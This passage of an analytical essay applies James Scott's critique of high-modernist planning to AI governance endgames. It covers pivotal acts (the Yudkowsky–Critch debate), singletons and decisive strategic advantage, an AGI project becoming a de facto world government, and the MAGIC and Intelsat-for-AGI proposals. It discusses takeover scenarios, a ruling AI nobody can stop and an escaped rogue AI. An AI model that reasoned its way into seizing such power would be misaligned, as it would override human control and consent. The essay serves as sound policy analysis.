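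| The resulting society | Mild, apart from the benefits it gives up | Extreme: a few people's choices may reach into work, politics and war |

Scott's worst cases were extreme in the last two rows, so those rows should count for most when anyone uses his account to predict mass suffering. The ban looks like the more radical plan if it is judged by the first row alone. The four questions need separate answers for each target. For example, a legislature could stop the ban by withdrawing from it, and companies could start training again. But if a superintelligence already ran much of the economy and the army, a court might have no practical way to overrule the people who controlled it, however carefully the law had limited their powers over chips.

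A plan aimed at one target can also affect others. Breeders of hybrid corn set out to improve a plant and made farmers dependent on seed companies. Anyone who scores a plan therefore has to trace its effects beyond the target that the planners name. A defender of an AI monopoly can't show that the test doesn't apply just by pointing out that the rules mention only data centres.

Some people think even a bare ban would be hard on society. AI Impacts quotes Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but also saw a better than even chance that without AI, people would be dead or their societies in steep decline within a century. He still thought short, careful pauses might help. AI Impacts considers his forecast for a world without AI far too gloomy. The four questions cannot settle this disagreement because they cover what a plan imposes, not what people lose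 when a technology never arrives.

### Machine learning as a successor to high modernism

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) apply Scott's ideas to machine learning itself. They argue that it continues the work of high-modernist bureaucracy, since both sort people and things into categories that organisations then act on. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses a system that labels the contents of an image as a literal example of legibility.

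A nineteenth-century bureaucracy put people into a few broad classes. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's choices can move them to another or help create a new one. Farrell and Fourcade call the result high-tech modernism. High modernists claimed that experts knew best, while technology firms claim that their algorithms express what the crowd wants. The firms still choose the algorithms' goals, such as keeping people scrolling, but few users can see them do it.

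American credit shows why this matters. Until the 1970s lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, or refused to lend in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual scores, and later models used signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities survived, but borrowers found them harder to see and to fight together. In the older systems, people who knew how officials had classified them could object, and officials sometimes changed the categories. A machine-learning system adjusts its categories in response to people's behaviour, often without their knowing it has classified them.

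This argument strengthens the case for applying the test in two ways. Advanced AI can make people legible, so a project that controls the best systems gains Scott's first element, even if its founders wanted only to prevent a catastrophe. Hidden categories also make organised resistance harder, which brings a society closer to the fourth element. But Farrell and Fourcade wrote mainly about companies such as Facebook and Amazon, which sell in markets and try to dominate them. Their criticism therefore applies to muddling through as well as to a designed endgame, and it is not evidence that a single project to build superintelligence would fail. The works by Farrell and his co-authors are also less independent of one another than their number suggests.

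Machine learning may weaken Scott's argument about lost knowledge, because it can keep much of the detail that a census form throws away. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) aims to use language models to make human meaning legible to states, companies and other institutions, which have had to rely on standardized measures. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell left open whether such models would ease the problems Scott described or make them worse. He wrote that a language model is neither a set of explicit rules nor mētis.

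The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two reasons to doubt that better models would be enough. First, Chinese officials have long manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and they could also manipulate the documents a language model uses to prepare its reports. Second, a government that punishes open dissent suppresses the behaviour a system would need to learn from to predict unrest.

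## Testing pivotal acts by a small team

A pivotal act would affect the artefact more directly than any other designed endgame, because its usual purpose is to stop other people from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, defined the term and made the best-known argument for such acts. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt instead, but the argument is still worth testing because even a leading critic accepts most of its premises.

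### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky originally called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, whether it saved the world or destroyed it. By late 2021, researchers were using "pivotal act" only for the good kind. He made the definition strict because he expected people to call any work pivotal if it might help a little. He compared the future to a deck of cards dealt until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

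A pivotal act in this sense need not attack anyone. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a team uses a limited AI to copy the minds of fifty researchers into computers, where they think 10,000 times faster. Each would get more than 800 years of working time in a month. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have a far better chance than researchers racing against everyone else at normal speed. By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the term mainly for acts that prevent other people from building an AI that destroys the world, and most of the later dispute is about such acts.

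### Why Yudkowsky thought one was necessary

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the spread of hardware and knowledge. He guessed that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. If all the leading developers agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped everywhere. He saw little prospect of even that agreement, because the heads of some large AI groups openly scorned talk of safety.

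A careful developer therefore cannot protect the world just by building something harmless. Yudkowsky's example of a perfectly safe object was a sponge, which does nothing to stop a careless rival six months later. He also rejected the hope that a weak AI might do something decisive. People cannot shut down every dangerous project today because opponents of roughly equal strength can stop them. An AI that could do it for them would need abilities well beyond theirs, and it could use those abilities to do enormous harm if its goals were wrong.

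He thought the only option left was to build a powerful AI, make it reliable for one enormous task, and use it to end the danger. Restricting the AI to one task matters because a team might make it reliable for that task long before they could build an AI that anyone should trust with everything people value.

Yudkowsky thought developers would have to get alignment right on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system, and were not on course to do so. He wrote that he would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His point was that the field could not meet even this low standard. But the figure also shows how much harm the argument can justify for someone who believes the alternative is extinction.

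He used his well-known example of a pivotal act, destroying the world's AI chips, as a stand-in to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and added that he did not advocate it. He thought every real candidate he knew of was too far outside respectable opinion to discuss. This makes the idea hard to assess, because outsiders can examine the argument that somebody must act but have no actual plan to check for side effects.

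### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch answered this line of argument in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably would if the world let them continue after someone had built a safe AGI. But he denied that the first team should shut down the others by force. He argued that a company approaching AGI would probably develop other startling abilities first, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to act alone.

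Much of Critch's post describes the harm such a plan does before anyone carries it out. A team that intends to attack its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate that intention, and other organisations will be reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence. Rivals will hear about the plan from people who leave, and fear of it will give them another reason to race.

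Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured acts of this kind, though he wrote that the successful AI companies did not seem to favour them. He still wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware in case, for example, a dangerous AI escaped onto the internet, but he thought AI developers were the wrong people to plan for it.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch distinguished a result from the way it is reached. He imagined an "AI immune system" that combined much better internet security with devices that can physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built or installed parts of it. He thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because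 it would not keep alarming people about one group's plans to change the whole world, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied to Critch's sequel by asking who would run the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying chips to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a strong criticism of the immune system, but it does not answer Critch's point that a developer who plans to attack the others makes all of them more dangerous in the meantime.

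In the discussion under *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Yudkowsky challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. He wrote that this should be much simpler, and that until someone managed it, he would regard Critch's alternative as a fairytale about a brighter world. Critch conceded that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions.

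John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the same comparison. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and had seen frightening demonstrations of it, yet they had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder, because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. He later conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work over the previous year and thought he deserved to lose some credit as a forecaster, but he still did not expect a ban.

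Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems with a lone team's plan without comparing its chances with those of joint action by governments. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by multiple orders of magnitude, even after allowing for others' reactions. By that estimate, if a lone team had a 10% chance, governments acting together could have no more than about 0.1%. He gave no calculation to support this very strong claim.

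A simple model shows what the two sides would need to estimate. Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody plans a pivotal act, including whatever hope there is that governments will step in. Let *s* be the chance that a planned act succeeds. If it fails, the distrust and racing it has caused leave a higher chance of catastrophe, *r*. Planning the act reduces the overall risk only if:

(1 − *s*) × *r* < *b*, which is the same as *s* > 1 − *b*/*r*

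Suppose, with invented figures, that a failed plan adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, up to a maximum of 100%. Someone who puts *b*, the risk without the plan, at 10% should support the plan only if it has a better than 50% chance of success. If *b* is 50%, the plan needs about a 17% chance, and if *b* is 99%, it needs only 1%, because failure can add at most one percentage point. People who agree about everything Critch wrote on distrust and racing can therefore disagree about pivotal acts if they disagree about how likely disaster already is. The model favors the act because it treats every success as safe, when a team that had just overpowered the rest of the world might go on to rule it badly.

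Rob Bensinger of MIRI disliked the idea that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble, and compared it instead to a particular key for a particular lock. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He argued that, similarly, a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but still leave the world more exposed to one. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and thought people should choose one if it proved more likely to work. He opposed treating pivotal acts as shameful to discuss, because people would then have to plan one in a rush if humanity turned out to need it.

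Another critic raised the objection closest to Scott's, arguing that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic interventions. A nuclear power station is safe because its designers add many layers of protection that keep one failure from spreading. Heroic firefighters may occasionally prevent a disaster, but nobody would make them the main safety measure. The critic gave a planned pivotal act roughly a 2 to 5% chance of turning out to be the solution.

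Bensinger replied that a general distrust of heroism cannot rule out that AI is an exception. People who relied on the rule would get no warning when they met an exception, he argued, and in this case they would die. His logic is right, because a record of failed interventions only affects the starting odds, and good enough evidence about AI could outweigh it. But evidence of the danger would not be enough. Wars and revolutions also looked exceptional to people living through them, and often were, but that did not make every drastic plan a good one. A defender of pivotal acts also has to show that a small team could recognise the right moment and would then act well.

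One reply under *Pivotal Act Intentions* proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who find themselves able to commit one should do so, after weighing the risk that their own AI is unsafe against the risk that somebody else soon builds a worse one. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this judgement. One reason is the pressure to act before rivals do, which Critch describes. Even if teams are unbiased, the risk of a mistake grows with the number of teams able to act. If five teams could act, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly trusting its AI, the chance that at least one would act on that mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

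Other people asked what the team would do the day after the act. A commenter under Critch's first post expected every government to treat the team as an enemy, and factories to start making chips again. The commenter thought the team would then have to defeat the world's armies, and probably take over their governments too. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after GPT-5's release in 2025, also criticizes the idea for focusing on hardware and neglecting people and power structures.

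A comment on *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* accepts much of this. It explains that the AI would have to keep destroying new chips, and would need either government support or the ability to resist governments. The AI's makers would also need a way to stop it once people knew how to build safe AI, or humanity would lose most of the benefits forever. In this version, the single act becomes permanent policing of the world's computers, and the team looks much more like a singleton.

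A process that involves many governments could still depend on one team. Another commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions* pointed out that a research group might use its AI to persuade governments to act on its behalf. With a strong enough AI, this could range from ordinary lobbying to a hidden takeover.

### What MIRI recommends now

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Its chief executive explained in an update that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI than in an international agreement. Pivotal acts belong to the first approach. MIRI changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was less promising.

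MIRI's more recent recommendations go further in the same direction. The 2025 draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states stop developing superintelligence until it can be done safely. In a June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, MIRI called a halt the only one of its four scenarios without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm. The newsletter does not mention pivotal acts.

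MIRI could make this change while keeping most of the 2022 argument. Yudkowsky had written that restraint would only delay disaster unless progress in chips and algorithms stopped worldwide, and the draft agreement tries to restrict both. MIRI is now less pessimistic about governments and more pessimistic about alignment, which any safe pivotal act would have required.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argues that only lawful, uniform and worldwide force can prevent disaster. He wants its rules to be so clear that everyone can predict the force and avoid it. The essay is mainly an argument against individual violence, so it does not retract what he wrote in 2022. He gives two main reasons against such violence, and only the second applies to pivotal acts. The first is that attacking one company is useless because others will buy the chips and carry on, whereas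 a pivotal act would by definition stop all of them. The second is that people are right to fear violence from sources they cannot predict. A private team that overpowered its rivals without warning would be such a source.

### How the plan scores

The table applies three of the four questions to a pivotal act that forcibly stops other projects and to Critch's alternative. It leaves out the fourth, what each plan would have to make legible, because the answer depends on how the plan would find those projects.

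| Question | Forcible pivotal act, as argued for in 2022 | Pivotal process, as proposed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is its blueprint? | High: the team cannot try it on a small scale or revise it afterwards | Middling: the aim is fixed, but members can change their methods |
| Who can stop it? | High once it begins: only the team, if anyone | Middling: members can delay it or withdraw |
| Whose knowledge and consent does it bypass? | High: almost everyone's | Middling, but high if members force others to take part |

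A defender could dispute the first score because Scott's planners were sure of themselves, while Yudkowsky expected most attempts to fail and published no blueprint. But the score also depends on whether bad results can change the plan, and the team has to commit fully before it sees any results, however modest its members are.

The second score would be lower before the act. A government could close the laboratory, and employees could expose the plan or refuse to work on it. These checks depend on somebody outside the inner circle knowing about the plan, so the team has a reason to keep it secret. The third score would depend on the act. Copying fifty willing researchers into computers would not coerce anyone at first, and somebody could switch the computers off. Bensinger liked a version in which thousands of fast-thinking copies would watch AI projects around the world and intervene when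 one became dangerous. That would be less destructive than attacking all AI chips, but it would give the people running those projects no more say.

In other ways a pivotal act is unlike Scott's cases. It needs no large bureaucracy, and it aims to prevent one thing, not to redesign how people farm, live or work. Tanzania's planners needed farmers to grow food in the new villages, so their ignorance of farming ruined the result. A team that only wanted to disable machines would not need the owners' cooperation, so Scott's argument about practical knowledge gives less reason to expect the team to fail at its own aim. The argument is a stronger reason to expect harm to everyone else, because the team could not know all the ways hospitals, laboratories and businesses had come to rely on those machines.

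The team would also begin without two of the four elements that Scott thought a full disaster needs: an authoritarian state and a society unable to resist. But a successful pivotal act would create both. An AI strong enough to stop every other project in the world would give its owners more coercive power than any state in Scott's book had, and would leave other people with little means of resisting.

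A mistake in a pivotal act could be harder to repair than the mistakes in Scott's cases. Tanzanian villagers could evade some of the officials' orders, and German foresters could plant mixed woods again. A pivotal act with a misaligned AI might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Yudkowsky himself stresses this danger in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which begins with Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years before its battery began to fail. No technician could reach it, but its engineers had planned for later problems, and controllers could send it new software. In 1982, an update meant to help the battery accidentally overwrote the data that pointed the antenna at Earth, and controllers never regained contact.

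A pivotal process does better because its members can make smaller mistakes and learn from them. One country could install shutdown devices, find that they disabled harmless equipment, and warn the others before they copied the design. This advantage lasts only while countries are free to wait or refuse. If the process works only when every country joins, its members will eventually have to decide what to do about a country that refuses, which Critch's example does not address.

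## Testing a singleton

A team that had to keep destroying new AI chips would need lasting authority over the whole world, and so would an alliance that had to overrule every country refusing to join it. The usual definition of such a world order, called a singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The definition requires only that it have these powers, so a singleton might seldom use them.

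The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with no ruler, such as one based on a shared moral code. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can tell who breaks it, everyone else gains by joining, and the code may spread to the whole world. Bostrom counted such a code as an agency in a broad sense if it was detailed enough to coordinate what societies do.

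Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. In an arms race, each state builds weapons because the others do, and all of them pay for it even if no war follows. The race between AI developers is a similar problem. A singleton created in advance might also stop one group from using a sudden technological lead against everybody else. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is weak evidence that the next step will be a singleton, since every earlier stage left many groups side by side.

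He also admitted the main danger, which is that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilization does, not just one state. Surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let the singleton suppress every internal challenge and last forever.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Many AI planners expect that any singleton would arise through a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, though the holder could choose not to dominate anyone. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the level required changes over time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it.

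Readers discussed historical examples in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. One proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men twice defeated an empire. Others replied that the Spaniards also had many local allies and carried diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity. The first reader thought the United States could also have dominated the world with its earliest atomic bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

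In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a decisive advantage would depend on very fast change, especially if it surprised most of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest share of world output. He also thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's.

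### How a project could become a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The obvious arrangement gives the project's board the final say over what the AGI obeys, including any changes to its written rules. The board then controls the AGI and the systems the project builds later. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. The project could later give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

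The argument assumes that alignment works. If it doesn't, the board controls nothing, and the AI may end up in charge. The board's control also depends on the law and on good security. A legislature could require the AI to refuse illegal orders even from the board, and thieves who copied the weights might be able to make their copy obey them.

The intelligence explosion also has to be fast, last a long time and stay mostly inside the project. The faster and longer AI improves, the more capable the project's systems become. The project's lead over everyone else also depends on needing little help from outsiders. Hadshar and MacAskill think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they do not know how fast, long or concentrated it would be. They say only that nobody can rule out an extreme one.

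Tom Davidson examined whether the gains would stay in one place in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His simplest model, for countries that neither trade nor copy one another, is:

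*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets how fast output grows. Suppose *k* is 1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. When *t* reaches 0.4, the first country's output is 10 and the second's is about 1.7, so the first country's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold.

Trade weakens this result because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. If the United States had a quarter of world output and the other three quarters traded freely, the rest of the world would outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output, and would have to bear the cost of replacing essential imports such as chipmaking machines. Davidson found copying the most convincing objection, since followers can take a robot apart or train their models on the leader's. He concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow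 the rest only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. One reply under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they might not help rivals catch up with a country progressing at 100 times the normal rate.

A leader in AGI might become dominant without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled a leader and a follower. In some simulations the leader pulled away because using AI widely taught it how to build better AI, or because its extra income paid for more hardware. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the lead tended to fade in 20 to 24% of simulations, and the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower by year 20 in 39 to 62%. Sytsma drew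 the inputs from very wide assumed ranges and left out misaligned AI, so these figures are not forecasts. A much poorer country might also be able to resist the leader if it had nuclear weapons. In the model, a follower that acted early could delay or avoid many of the slower routes to dominance, but it could do little once an intelligence explosion was well under way.

Outsiders might also force the project to share power before its lead became decisive. Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could demand a copy of a national project's weights and threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. An international project would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and fewer rivals. Hadshar and MacAskill still see an advantage in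 one, since its members could resist from inside if one government became authoritarian. A commenter under *Thoughts on AGI and world government* doubted that government control would be safe, because democracies have never been tested when officials could seize so much power so quickly.

The singleton scenario requires four conditions: alignment works, the intelligence explosion is large enough, its gains stay in one project, and nobody intervenes in time. If each condition has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 24%. These figures are invented, but they show how a scenario can be less likely than not and still deserve preparation.

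### Scores for three forms

Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers arrangements too different for a single score to mean much. The table compares a constitutional world federation, a dominant AGI project and a ruling AI. It again leaves out legibility.

| Question | World federation | Dominant project | Ruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain is its blueprint? | Middling: members can amend its laws, but cannot first try a world government on a small scale | Middling: its leaders may have no settled plan for society, but nothing forces them to revise one | High: it can change its methods, but perhaps not a mistaken goal |
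| Who can stop it? | Middling: voters and courts can restrain it, but no single country can leave at will | Middling at first, high once its lead is decisive | High: nobody |
| Whose knowledge and consent does it bypass? | Middling: everyone has a vote, but outvoted countries must comply | High: almost everyone outside the project | High on consent, perhaps lower on knowledge |

The federation does best because it keeps representative institutions, which Scott sees as the main barrier against disastrous schemes. But it cannot score low on who can stop it. If a country were free to leave and build its own superintelligence, it could threaten the federation's supremacy, so the federation would not be a singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* also argues that a world government would worsen voter ignorance, which is already a problem in national democracies.

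Scott's planners usually had a vision of society before they had the power to impose it, whereas the leaders of a dominant project might gain the power first. They could begin without high-modernist ambitions, wanting only to build AGI safely. But Rathenau's success in wartime gave him a plan for peacetime, and leaders who had just automated an economy might be even more tempted to redesign the society around it.

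A ruling AI could ask billions of people what they need, and so might learn more from them than any planning ministry could. Tanzanian farmers, for example, could have told it which fields flooded. But consulting people does not give them the power to refuse its plans. The AI's makers might keep the power to correct its goals, which would lower the first two scores, but then whoever held that power would be the highest authority and the AI would be their instrument.

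### No outside

Every scheme in Scott's book depended on people or places that its planners did not fully control. Some were local, such as the traders who bartered for spare parts in East Germany. Soviet villagers survived sixty years of collectivization partly through their own ingenuity, and Scott thought their resistance and dispirited work did as much to end the collective farms as political change in Moscow. Help also came from abroad, as when Tanzania imported food after harvests fell short and American breeders found a Mexican variety of corn that resisted the corn blight.

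Bostrom listed several ways other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong. They may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, supply it with new technology, or show its people that reform is possible. A bad singleton would face no independent states, so none of these remedies would work.

In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan described another way that foreign countries weaken dictatorships. A totalitarian system lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the system has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn may turn them against the system. A world government would have no free countries to keep up with, and an AI ruler that never aged might not need a successor.

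In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who support world government to prevent catastrophes could make a totalitarian one more likely.

A simple model shows why recovery from tyranny matters. If a free country has a yearly chance *d* of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a yearly chance *q* of ending, then in the long run the country spends *d*/(*d* + *q*) of its time under tyranny. That is a third if *d* is 1% and *q* is 2%. If a singleton is ten times less likely to become a tyranny, with *d* at 0.1%, but can never recover, the chance that it becomes one within a thousand years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

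A defender can use the same arithmetic against a world of rival states. If rivalry carries a 0.1% yearly chance of a war or an AI disaster that kills everyone, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is also about 63%, and extinction is also permanent. All these figures are invented, and Scott's cases don't help estimate the risk of extinction. But Scott thought that war often created the conditions for authoritarian schemes, so the defender can also argue that a singleton that ended war between states would remove one of their causes.

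### A singleton that does very little

Bostrom argues that a singleton need not be the rigid world bureaucracy that people fear. It could contain people and institutions with very different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and let elected representatives make its decisions. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. One member of the reading group imagined an AI that let human development continue normally and stepped in only to prevent an existential catastrophe. A good singleton could also deliberately keep its regions different so that people could compare them.

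Limiting a singleton to blocking one dangerous technology is a good answer to much of Scott's argument about practical knowledge, because the singleton could then leave farms and factories to the people who know how to run them. Regions with different policies would also provide some of the benefits of independent states, because people could move between them and copy policies that worked. But the regions could not rescue anyone from a bad central authority, because a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can defeat any threat to its supremacy, including a region that tries to overthrow it. The central authority could also end the regions' differences whenever it chose.

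An almost undetectable singleton would also be hard to hold to account. Another member of the reading group asked how anyone would know that such an AI existed, and people cannot vote out or resist a ruler they have not noticed. Even a singleton with very modest aims would need the means to find and stop secret AI projects everywhere, and if its aims later grew, it could use the same means against any other activity.

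## Testing a single international project

An international project would be easier to watch than a hidden ruler, because governments would have to found it, pay for it and agree on who runs it. Two designs, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, would give the project a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Several others are named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and include no prohibitions.

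### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the stricter of the two monopolies in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They argue that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model might become dangerous during training. They want one institution to do all advanced AI development under constant supervision, with a moratorium on training runs above a set size everywhere else. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

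MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Its exclusivity would depend on member states limiting other people's compute. Such a limit works only while the size of a training run is a good guide to what the model can do. As algorithms improve, smaller runs will produce dangerous models, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect the limit to fall over time. A ban that at first affected a few large companies would then reach more and more people.

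Because of the focus on safety, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to build versions they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable, and if not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence that safer designs of this kind will work. They also see a danger in success, because a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful if it leaked. Reviewers would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member states.

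Security would be extreme. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and each scientist would know only part of the work. Staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, which makes the example less reassuring.

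MAGIC would be collective in that every country could join and share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems, such as new medical treatments, and general-purpose systems would follow if they seemed safe enough. But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the moratorium but only a carefully chosen group take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own frontier research without being able to see what MAGIC was doing.

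This secrecy would weaken the kind of outside check that ended the use of DDT. A MAGIC scientist who warned the public about an unexpected harm could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing research might limit innovation, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The laboratories could then find one another's mistakes, though secrets could leak from each new site.

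Hausenloy and colleagues leave the hardest political questions open. They set aside whether states would agree to a moratorium and what laws would enforce it. They also do not propose a voting rule or say who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol is a good precedent for the moratorium but not for the monopoly, because no treaty gave one factory the sole right to keep making those chemicals.

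*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), a later work by one of the three, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A prohibition needs something like MAGIC's moratorium but not its laboratory.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is much more specific. He calls it work in progress and is sure that many of the details are wrong, but he includes a draft treaty, so a critic can check what each member would be able to do. Intelsat was both a commercial venture and a treaty organisation, and Forethought's podcast on the project series describes the model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon or a science project. Members would invest, own shares and receive profits.

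The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four have essential roles in making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Any other country, including China and Taiwan, could become an ordinary member, and so could large companies.

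Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs in 2025 probably passed a tenth of that. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the member was not giving its model the ability to automate much of AI research, since such a model might start an intelligence explosion outside the project.

Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. A country would therefore lose relatively little by staying out, but breaking the limit might ruin it if most of the world economy came to depend on AI.

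The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AGI, using their staff and methods. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks a large lead is worth it because the project could then slow down or pause at the dangerous moments, when it would also have AI researchers to help with safety. MAGIC would instead go slowly from the start. MacAskill's plan is riskier if the project's leaders find it hard to stop after spending enormous sums to get ahead.

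Two safeguards would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over. Half the computing would be on American territory and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill doubts the United States would accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

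The other device is a lock on the model's weights. The project would encrypt them and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on a fact about curves. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through any one point. In the same way, six points fix a curve of the form:

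*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

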